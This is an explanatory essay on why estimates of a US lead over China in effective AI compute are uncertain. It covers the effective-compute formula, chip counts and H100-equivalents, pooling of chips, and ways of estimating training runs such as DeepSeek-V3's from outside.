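# Why estimates of an AI lead in effective compute carry wide error bars

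## What effective compute is and how a lead is stated in it

Effective compute is the amount of computing used to train an AI model, multiplied by a factor for how efficiently the developer used it. Many claims that one country or company leads another in AI by some number of months rest on this measure. In October 2026 Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, put the American lead over China at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). A month later Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the lead at six to nine months and said the US had roughly seven times as much computing capacity. Converting a multiple like that into months takes a chain of steps, several of which rest on guesses.

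### Training compute

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, until it predicts its training data well. The work is arithmetic, and one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations. (Chip makers use a nearly identical abbreviation for operations per second, which is a speed and not an amount.)

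A rule of thumb for language models is that training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This figure covers only the main training run and excludes post-training, which is the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow it.

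Analysts count numbers this large in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, two are a factor of one hundred, and a threefold difference is about half an OOM.

### Why other improvements go into the same unit

Capability rises fairly steadily with training compute. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, illustrates this with invented figures in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from January 2025. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of some set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points. Suppose a developer then finds a better training method that reaches 40% for $5 million instead of $10 million. Amodei calls this a twofold "compute multiplier". The improvement may have nothing to do with chips, but it has the same effect as doubling the budget, so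 it can be expressed as a multiple of the budget.

Test scores are a poor alternative to effective compute because equal gains in score can reflect unequal progress. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, point out that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of five points. They instead held performance fixed and measured the compute needed to reach it. Their benchmark was AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 the best method needed 44 times fewer operations to match it.

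Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold, and efficiency on the AlexNet task grew 25-fold. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the two to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. To explain this figure, they ask the reader to imagine scaling up the models of 2012, with more data, more parameters and some tuning "but nothing more clever than that", until those models reached the abilities of 2018. Effective compute is the amount of computing this would have required. Nobody ran that experiment or could have afforded to. Hernandez and Brown call this part of their paper more speculative than the rest, and they suspect that 25 is too low, because efficiency measured after a capability first appears misses whatever made the capability possible.

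### The definition, and why efficiency is always relative

Written out, the definition is

E = A × C

where C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is effective compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives the same definition in words. Despite its name, A takes in better data as well as better algorithms, which is why some writers prefer "software progress" for its growth.

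A does not include savings from cheaper chips, however. Amodei's version of the curve is measured in dollars, so it shifts when hardware improves, while a curve measured in FLOP does not. The difference can be large. For one image-recognition target, Hernandez and Brown found a tenfold reduction in operations, while entrants in a public contest cut the dollar cost of the same target 184-fold.

A has no absolute value. It is a comparison between a method and some reference method, and it equals 1 for the reference. OpenAI, presenting the 2020 result, compared computing in different years to dollars before and after inflation: a fixed amount accomplished more in 2019 than in 2012. As with prices, someone has to pick the base year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, make this explicit. They let the effective number of parameters and the effective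 amount of data grow exponentially from a reference year Y₀:

N_eff = N × exp(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the year of the model, and α′ and β′ are the rates at which algorithmic progress increases effective parameters and effective data. Substituting N_eff and D_eff into the rule of thumb gives E ≈ 6 × N_eff × D_eff, which is C multiplied by exp((α′ + β′)(Y − Y₀)). This exponential factor is A, and it equals 1 in the reference year, Y₀. Choosing an earlier reference year multiplies every model's A by the same constant.

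The choice of base matters even within a single year. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. Hernandez and Brown calculate that if training had stopped there, the 44-fold gain would have been 30-fold, even though the later methods were the same.

This is less of a problem when comparing two developers, because dividing one's effective compute by the other's cancels any shared reference, but two other difficulties remain.

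First, the formula of Ho and colleagues depends only on the date, so two developers training in the same month get the same A. A trend of this kind therefore cannot show which of them has the better methods, and an analyst must use other evidence to estimate a lead in efficiency. One of those researchers acknowledges in Epoch AI's article that the assumption of equal software quality across developers "is clearly false".

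The other is that a method may save more compute in a large run than in a small one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, therefore treats the gain as a function f(C), where the new method needs C/f(C) operations to match the old method using C. A single multiplier is the value of that function at one amount of compute, so it is incomplete unless that amount is stated.

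### A lead as a ratio

The lead of one developer over another is the ratio of their effective compute, which splits into two parts:

E₁/E₂ = (A₁/A₂) × (C₁/C₂)

A developer with 3 times the training compute and twice the efficiency of a rival has a sixfold lead in effective compute, or about 0.8 orders of magnitude. Converting that lead into months also requires the growth rate of effective compute.

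Multiplying the two ratios also multiplies their errors. If the compute ratio of 3 could be anything from 2 to 5, and the efficiency ratio of 2 anything from 1 to 4, the sixfold lead could be as small as twofold or as large as twentyfold, a proportionally wider range than that of either input.

A sixfold lead can come from six times the compute at equal efficiency or from equal compute at six times the efficiency. An efficiency lead is probably easier to lose, because methods, unlike chips, spread through publications and through researchers who change jobs.

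A single ratio also hides differences between models. Amodei grants that the scaling numbers are "a crude average that ignores a lot of details", and says his company's model was further ahead of its Chinese rival in coding than the average suggested. He has a commercial interest in making the claim about coding, but the general point is hard to dispute.

The term has a second meaning in the literature on AI-driven research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses "effective compute" for the amount of research labour that AI systems supply when they run on a given stock of chips. This meaning concerns the computing needed to run models rather than to train them, so figures for one meaning do not apply to the other.

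### Models that inherit ability

Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, does not fit the definition well. DistilBERT, an early case that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT for 3% of the compute. Taken at face value, that is an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold. But DistilBERT required BERT to have been trained first, and the usual way of counting leaves out the compute used for that training. Epoch AI also notes that a developer whose largest run so far is 10²⁵ FLOP can use distillation to reproduce its existing abilities with less compute, but not to reach higher ones with the same 10²⁵ FLOP.

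In a comparison of rivals, the compute spent elsewhere may have been spent by the other side. If a follower distils the leader's models, it will show a high A that comes partly from the leader's work, and the estimate will overstate what the follower could do alone.

### What people use the figures for

The oldest use of lead estimates is in arguments for export controls. In his January 2025 essay, Amodei judged that the Chinese company DeepSeek had produced a model close to American ones seven to ten months older, and argued that restrictions on chip sales would decide whether China could keep up. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) puts American systems "at least several months ahead", adds that such estimates are necessarily uncertain, and proposes tighter controls to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with the companies whose chip supply it wants to restrict, so its figures deserve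 scrutiny, though its wording here is careful enough.

More recently, people have used the same figures to debate slowing AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls for slower progress in capabilities without giving up the American lead, which presupposes some idea of how large the lead is. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the US can do this because its real advantage is having nine times China's AI compute, not a research lead of a few months. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in a LessWrong essay, doubt that months are the right thing to ask about. They ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down, which requires separating what Chinese developers can do on their own from what they derive from American models and chips.

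A third use is more worrying. Amodei writes that a temporary lead might become a durable one, because AI systems can help to build better AI systems. If the government that is behind believes this, it has a reason to steal, sabotage or use force before the lead becomes decisive. That incentive depends on what the government believes about the gap, so a wrong figure stated with confidence could be dangerous.

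### The chain of an estimate

An estimate that starts from hardware and ends in a judgement about power passes through eight links.

| Link | What the analyst needs | Observed or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chips | The AI chips that each side can reach | Partly observed; smuggled chips and chips rented abroad are estimates |
| 2. Share | The part of them that one developer can use | Partly observed through company statements; future pooling is assumed |
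| 3. Run | The FLOP in a particular training run | Observed if the developer publishes it, otherwise inferred |
| 4. Efficiency | A, relative to a stated reference | Inferred from public models; often assumed equal across developers |
| 5. Hidden gains | Methods that a developer keeps secret | Assumed |
| 6. Post-training | Abilities that further training could bring out | Mostly assumed, with some test cases |
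| 7. Months | The growth rate that converts a ratio into time | Arithmetic on an assumed rate |
| 8. Strategic power | What the lead allows its holder to do | Judgement |

Even the links with the best data depend on quantities that are hard to verify. Sullivan said that China makes only about 4% as many chips as the American company Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40%. Smuggling and remote access are the hardest part to observe, and they change the first link by a factor of ten. At the third link, Amodei remarks that outsiders could verify the size of DeepSeek's model (N in C ≈ 6ND) but not the number of tokens in its training (D), which they had to take on trust.

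A forecast by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development, shows how much a lead can shrink when measured between individual projects instead of countries. It estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, a ratio of five to one. But those chips are spread across many companies. In the forecast, China pools its supply until one project holds 10% of world compute, while the leading American company holds 15 to 20%, so the ratio between the two projects is only 1.5 to 2. The group expects methods to leak quickly in both directions, so it adds little for efficiency and estimates a Chinese lag of three to six months. The national ratio described chips that already existed, but the result depended much more on how far each side would concentrate its chips, which nobody could observe in 2024. Parrack's figures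 for 2026 narrow in the same way, from nine to one between the countries to about 3.5 to one between leading developers.

One can also skip most of the chain and compare finished models. Epoch AI, which uses many benchmarks to place models on a single scale, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. This is much closer to measurement, but it covers only models that outsiders can test, and it shows only the past gap. A government deciding on chip sales or a slowdown wants to know about models that do not exist yet or that a developer has not shown to anyone, and it has to start from the chips to estimate those.

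## Counting chips and finding the share one developer can use

There is no public register of AI chips, so analysts estimate the total from company accounts, press reports and satellite images. They then convert different chips to a common unit, subtract those that sit idle or do other work, and divide the rest among developers and among each developer's tasks.

### Counting the chips

Epoch AI keeps a public count of AI chips that other analysts build on. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, describe methods that vary by chip designer. For the American companies Nvidia and AMD, they divide revenue from AI chips by an estimated price. AMD said its AI chips earned more than $5 billion in 2024, but it usually reports them together with its server processors, so the quarterly split is a guess. AMD's MI300X cost between $10,000 and $15,000, so a billion dollars of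 sales could mean anywhere from 67,000 to 100,000 chips.

Amazon designs its own chips and doesn't sell them to outsiders, so their number can't be estimated by dividing sales revenue by price. To estimate it, You and colleagues started from two large campuses that Amazon built for Anthropic, where satellite images and company statements suggested there were about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. They judged this to be about half of the total, which they put at 2 to 3 million.

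The count is weaker for Huawei, China's leading chip designer, because it relies on outside analysts who disagree. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected 653,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, while Bernstein expected 350,000 and Bloomberg reported about 300,000. You and colleagues preferred SemiAnalysis for its detail. They estimated that all Huawei chips of that year were equivalent to 450,000 to 620,000 Nvidia H100s. The same conversion applied to Bernstein's figures gives about 390,000, which is below that range, so the stated interval is narrower than the spread among the analysts it draws on.

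Across all designers, most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two, or about a factor of 1.5 in either direction from the middle estimate.

Capital spending offers a rough check. In written testimony to a congressional committee, Kyle Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. These sums also pay for buildings and power, and a dollar buys less computing in China. The AI Futures Project cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and it estimates that export controls make computing about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. Together, these figures imply that American companies bought about 6.4 times as much new compute as Chinese ones.

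A third method is to add up known data centres. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) provides a dataset of such sites, but datasets like this omit many Chinese sites. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's cluster data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Its own building-by-building count is over 24 gigawatts for China, against 56 for the United States at the end of 2026. The resulting ratio of 2.3 to 1 is far below any published ratio of chips. Electrical capacity is a poor proxy for AI compute, since a data centre may house ordinary servers, older chips or nothing.

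### H100-equivalents

To add different chips together, analysts express each as a number of H100s, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by that of the H100, then multiplies by the number of chips:

H100-equivalents = n × (r / r_H100)

Here n is the number of chips and r is the peak rate. "8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers, and "dense" means that the rate includes no speed-up from skipping zeros. Google's TPUv7 chip has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

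The conversion uses only arithmetic speed, but a chip must also fetch numbers from memory, and in a large training run thousands of chips must exchange results over a network. This can matter a lot for the chips Nvidia designed around American export rules. The H800 has roughly the arithmetic speed of the H100 but a slower network connection. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts each of the 116,423 H800s that China bought as one H100-equivalent, which probably overrates them for training. The H20 has slow arithmetic but very fast memory. Nearly 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at serving users.

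The same problem affects American chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, points out that the H200 is better at running models than the H100 because of its memory, although both contain the same logic die, the part that does the arithmetic. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. An analyst who measured agent capacity would therefore find almost twice as much growth as one who measured 8-bit compute on the same chips.

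For Huawei's chips, even the arithmetic speed is uncertain. You et al. found no published 8-bit figure for the 910C and assumed it was double the 16-bit one. According to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how much of the rated speed Chinese developers get in practice, because independent tests of the hardware and its software are lacking. A shortfall would make the American lead larger than the count suggests.

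### From chips sold to chips a developer can use

Epoch AI's count includes chips from the moment the seller delivers them, often to a company that assembles servers. Epoch AI notes that getting them into a working data centre can take months more. Because the computing power sold each quarter has been rising about 2.5-fold a year, a country that takes three months longer to install its chips has about a fifth less running at any moment than its purchases imply. Reports of high vacancy in Chinese data centres suggest that idle capacity could be a bigger problem there, but nobody has published a good figure for idle AI chips.

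Companies also use AI chips for work that has little to do with developing models. Google and Meta use many to rank content and choose advertisements, and Google also rents chips to customers. Google owns around 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, used only about a third of that at the end of 2025. For OpenAI and Anthropic, counting owned chips instead understates the compute they use, because they own almost none of their chips.

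Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates use directly, from disclosures of electrical power, financial filings and analysis of data centres. Its figures for December 2025 are:

| Developer | H100-equivalents used (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
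| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are the widest, because outsiders do not know how the parent companies divide their chips. SpaceXAI's interval is the narrowest, probably because it has relied mainly on its own data centres, which outsiders can observe. OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its electrical capacity over time: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Even with those figures, Epoch AI had to estimate which chips the power was running.

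Some of these errors cancel in a ratio. If Epoch AI has overestimated the total number of Nvidia chips, it has probably overestimated the chip counts of several American developers at once, and their ranking may stay the same. The errors cancel much less in a comparison with a Chinese developer, because estimates of Huawei's output and of smuggled or rented chips have separate errors.

No comparable table exists for Chinese developers, and their use of rented chips is particularly hard to trace. For example, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, rented 2,304 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Norway from the British cloud company Nscale. The deal accounted for nearly three quarters of Nscale's 2025 sales, but Nscale did not name the customer in the filing for its stock-market listing. The Financial Times made the connection public, according to Dina (2026), *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer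 before its IPO*. The contract covers fewer than 6,000 H100-equivalents, so well over a hundred similar contracts would be needed to reach the totals that analysts think Chinese companies rent.

### Training, experiments and serving users

A developer puts only part of its chips into any one training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D (which includes training) and inference (running finished models for users). In 2024, R&D had a larger share, and most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs. If experiments again took most of the R&D compute in 2025, final runs used less than a quarter of OpenAI's total. In a fleet the size of OpenAI's in December, that would be fewer than 440,000 of 1.74 million H100-equivalents.

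These proportions depend on the developer's strategy and can change quickly. Suppose an American developer has 3.5 times as many chips as a Chinese rival and uses a quarter of them for final runs, while the rival uses half. The ratio for final runs is then 1.75 to 1. The rival has a smaller share of its chips left for experiments and customers, which may slow its research or reduce its revenue. An analyst who assumes the same split for both developers would wrongly put the ratio for final runs at 3.5 to 1, and there is little evidence about how Chinese developers split their chips.

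### Why published ratios disagree

ChinaTalk made the most detailed public attempt to count every chip that Chinese developers can use. Its middle estimate is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 460,000 came from legal imports, 452,000 from smuggling and 904,000 from Chinese designers, and roughly a million are chips abroad that Chinese companies rent. The estimate for rented chips ranges from 600,000 to 1.8 million and includes a multiplier for undiscovered arrangements. A second ChinaTalk analyst independently estimated the total from the computing power that Chinese models seem to need, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. Such close agreement must be partly luck, because both estimates are uncertain, and ChinaTalk is confident of the number only to within an order of magnitude.

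An analyst's choice of which chips to include can change the ratio of American to Chinese compute more than any counting error. According to Epoch AI, five American companies owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies owned just over 5%. With a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, that is 14 million against a little over one million, or about 13 to 1. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts those at 660,000, and adding them lowers the ratio to about 8 to 1. Adding ChinaTalk's estimate of a million rented chips lowers it to about 5 to 1.

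The estimate of smuggled chips has a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Court cases and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest depends on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes a detection rate between 10% and 80%. Even if everything else in the calculation is right, and leaving aside rented chips, this interval puts the ratio anywhere from about 5 to 1 to about 10 to 1.

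Most published figures fall within that span:

| Source | US to China | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 5 to 1 | Advanced chips in 2024 (75% against 15% of the world total) |
| RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) | 6.4 to 1 | Total compute for all purposes (77% against 12%) |
| Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* | about 7 to 1 | Compute that has ended up in each country since 2022 (72% against about 10%) |
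| Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency | about 7 to 1 | Compute capacity in late 2026, with no breakdown |
| Institute for Progress, late 2026 | about 8 to 1; 10 to 1 | The countries; the top five labs |
| Parrack | 9 to 1; about 3.5 to 1 | The countries; one leading lab on each side |

Part of the difference comes from the estimates' dates. The earliest figure is the lowest, and both Epoch AI and Wang think that China has been falling further behind, but the definitions vary too much for the table to confirm this. Epoch AI's 7 to 1 comes from customs records and data on domestic production, so it reflects where chips are, not who uses them. A chip in Malaysia that ByteDance rents counts for neither country. Customs records also have gaps. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

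The comparisons between labs point in opposite directions because they cover different sets of labs. A ratio between groups of labs can exceed the national ratio if American chips are more concentrated in the leading group than Chinese chips are. A ratio between single leaders can be much smaller than the national one if the largest Chinese developer has an unusually big share of its country's chips. Parrack's two figures imply that this developer's share is about 2.6 times its American counterpart's share of American chips.

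Forecasts are even less certain because they depend on policy. IFP estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if Washington banned all chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any, but less than four times as much if Washington allowed sales of one Nvidia model, the B30A. Both figures cover only the chips added that year. The ratio of total stocks would change more slowly, but only slightly so if stocks keep growing as they have.

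### What pooling would do to the ratio

The ratio between two leading projects follows from the national ratio and from how concentrated each country's chips are:

project ratio = national ratio × (s_US / s_China)

where s is the share of a country's chips that its leading project can use. In the AI Futures Project's forecast of a pooled Chinese project, s_China is 10/15, or two thirds, and s_US is between 15/75 and 20/75, or 20% to 27%. That is how a national ratio of 5 to 1 becomes 1.5 or 2 to 1. Without pooling, the gap between projects can be wider than the gap between countries. The same forecast gave Google about 15% of world compute in 2024 and DeepSeek barely 1%, or 15 to 1, though Google did not use all of its chips for AI.

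More recent counts make pooling look more important than it did in that forecast. Two thirds of ChinaTalk's count of 2.8 million H100-equivalents is 1.9 million, slightly more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Chips rented abroad would be hard to bring into a state project because foreign companies control them. Without them, two thirds of the remaining chips is 1.2 million, which gives OpenAI an advantage of about 1.4 to 1. But if OpenAI used half of its chips to serve customers and the Chinese project served none, the Chinese project would have more compute for research and training.

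China might concentrate its chips with one developer. Wang argues that the Chinese state can concentrate resources on monumental tasks, and it has already secured the electricity that large data centres need. Even without a state project, Everlyn and colleagues report that the largest tenant leases a fifth of the country's data-centre capacity. The AI Futures Project also expects companies in general to concentrate their chips over time.

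Combining China's chips in one training run would be difficult because they come from Nvidia, AMD, Huawei and at least nine smaller Chinese designers. Many smuggled chips entered the country in small lots. One vendor described orders of 200 or 300 at a time, and Nvidia would not service a large cluster built from them. A national project would also take chips from companies that need them for paying customers. Wang describes a government more interested in using AI to improve manufacturing than in pursuing ever better models, as the American labs do.

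The AI Futures Project expected pooling to begin in 2026 and to be nearly complete by 2027, an assumption it called conservative, meaning favourable to China. In November 2026 Wang was still describing DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi as separate labs scrambling to rent or smuggle chips. American developers can concentrate compute without a government programme by renting it from one another. SpaceX already rents capacity to Anthropic and Google.

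Pooling on the scale of the forecast therefore seems unlikely in the short term, so a ratio between existing labs, such as Parrack's 3.5 to 1, is the better starting point for estimating a lead in 2026. A shift to pooling would probably be hard to hide completely. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has 345 million monthly users, and the company would struggle to serve them if a state project took most of its chips.

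## Estimating the size of a training run from outside

Chip counts limit how large a training run can be, but the formula for effective compute uses the number of operations the developer actually used. An outsider can estimate that number from the model, by counting the arithmetic that training must have taken, or from the hardware, by working out how much arithmetic the chips did. Both methods depend on facts from the developer, which the leading American developers now rarely publish.

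### The two formulas

An outsider can estimate training compute from the model using the rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four more. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, N is the number of active parameters, meaning those that process any one token.

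Counting from the hardware uses

C = n × t × p × u

where n is the number of chips, t is the training time in seconds, p is a chip's peak speed in operations per second, and u is utilisation, the share of that peak that the chips achieve in practice. They fall short of it because they often wait for data from memory or from other chips. Large training runs typically reach 30–50%, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its model database.

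OpenAI reported that its image model iGPT-L took about 2,500 chip-days to train on Nvidia's V100. It gave neither the number format nor the utilisation, so Epoch AI assumed 16-bit operations, which a V100 can do at 125 trillion per second, and 30% utilisation. That gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model where it can, because that avoids guessing the utilisation.

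### Both methods on DeepSeek-V3

In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek published enough to try both. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using the total number of parameters by mistake would give a figure 18 times too high.

The hardware method can use DeepSeek's reported 2.664 million hours of H800 time for the main run, or about 9.6 billion chip-seconds. The chip's peak speed is harder to determine because it depends on the number format. DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes faster, but kept 16-bit or higher precision for sensitive parts. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists the H800's peak as 989 trillion operations per second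 for 16-bit numbers and 1,513 trillion for 8-bit ones. DeepSeek writes that 8-bit arithmetic is in theory twice as fast as 16-bit, which would make the 8-bit peak 1,978 trillion.

| Peak speed assumed, per second | Utilisation if the run took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Estimate if one assumes 30–50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 989 trillion (16-bit) | 35% | 2.8–4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 1,513 trillion (8-bit, Denain and Wu) | 23% | 4.4–7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
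| 1,978 trillion (8-bit, double the 16-bit speed) | 17% | 5.7–9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

All three rows describe the same chips doing the same work. An outsider who knew only the chip-hours and combined an 8-bit peak with the usual utilisation range would overestimate the run's size by a factor of 1.3 to 2.9.

DeepSeek's engineers later counted 250 billion operations per token (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*), compared with 222 billion from 6N. The difference probably comes mostly from attention, the step that compares each token with earlier ones, which 6N leaves out. Their count puts the run at 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They also report that each chip achieved 385 trillion operations per second, 39% of the 16-bit peak, and multiplying that speed by the chip-seconds also gives 3.7 × 10²⁴. Under another convention, which includes the half of the attention calculation that a language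 model discards, the speed is 432 trillion and the total about 4.1 × 10²⁴. The published figures support totals from 3.3 to 4.1 × 10²⁴, a spread of about a quarter.

This agreement shows that DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with one another, but not that they are true. If DeepSeek had understated its token count and chip-hours by the same proportion, the two methods would still agree.

### When the developer publishes nothing

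OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of their most compute-intensive models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Chinese models appear to use less compute than American ones, but Stanford HAI says the comparison "cannot be fully substantiated" for recent years because the American figures are missing.

Developers can estimate their own training compute much more accurately than outsiders can. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that European Union guidelines require developers' estimates to be accurate to within 30%. Most of the error in outside estimates therefore comes from developers keeping details of their training runs secret.

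Few recent models have a public estimate of training compute. Among 24 models from January to May 2026 in Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models, only Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had one, at 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. None of the 15 American models had an estimate. The same table also has gaps for 2025, with figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 but none for Google's Gemini 3 Pro or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In mid-2025 Epoch AI published a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4, based mainly on analogy with an older Anthropic model and with rivals' models, but the newer table has no figure for it.

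Analysts have based existing estimates on indirect evidence, such as cost. Dividing the cost of a run by the rental price of a chip-hour gives the chip-hours, which the hardware formula converts into compute. Denain and Wu use the same relationship in reverse to estimate the cost of training runs at two Chinese companies, assuming a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and a utilisation of 15–35%. With those assumptions, even an exact cost would give a nearly fivefold range of compute. The cost is usually vague as well. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", from which Epoch AI estimated a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

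The speed at which a model produces text gives a clue to its size, since smaller models usually run faster. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses speed to suggest that OpenAI's "mini" models have several times fewer parameters than the full versions. But speed also depends on the chips and on how many users share them, and it gives no indication of how many tokens the model was trained on.

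When no other evidence is available, a model's training compute can be estimated from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models whose training compute is known, finds the compute that matches the score of the model in question, and then takes the median across benchmarks as its estimate. Epoch AI tested the method by hiding the known compute of several models and trying to recover it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

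For measuring a lead, this method's failure to separate compute from efficiency is a worse problem than its average error. A benchmark score reflects effective compute, A × C, so the curve yields C only if the undisclosed model is about as efficient as the reference models. If the developer has better methods, the estimate of C is too high, and an analyst who then multiplies it by an efficiency advantage counts that advantage twice. Epoch AI recognises this circularity and advises leaving such estimates out of studies that relate benchmarks to compute. It also declined to use the method on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which use extra compute while answering, as most leading models now do.

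### Epoch AI's confidence grades

Epoch AI attaches a grade to each entry in its database, and each grade stands for a 90% interval:

| Grade | Error factor, either way | Typical basis | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | The developer reports the inputs, or only utilisation needs a guess | OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Likely | 10 | Some important detail is ambiguous | Kimi K2.5, 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
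| Speculative | 31 | Plausible ranges replace most of the inputs | GPT-5, 6.6 × 10²⁵; Grok 4, 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

These grades are rough. Each one describes the least certain of three entries (compute, parameters and dataset size), so it can overstate the error in compute. The database guide uses GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative estimate, because the evidence on its hardware and training time is second-hand, but the Epoch AI model table grades it Likely. The best estimate of GPT-4's training compute is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with an error factor of 31 if the estimate is Speculative or 10 if it is Likely.

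Taken literally, the grade for GPT-5 allows anything from 2 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Chip counts can rule out the top of that range. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit speed, 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy about 650,000 H100s for 90 days, but OpenAI's final runs could have used only about 440,000, even with the larger fleet it had by December 2025. The bottom of the range would make GPT-5 a smaller run than DeepSeek-V3, which is hard to believe given OpenAI's hardware. An error factor of about 10 seems closer to what the combined evidence supports.

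### What the final run leaves out

Even if outsiders knew exactly how much compute a final training run used, they would now learn less about the developer than they would have in 2023. Each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5's pre-training would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP if it had followed that pattern. Instead, GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only months earlier.

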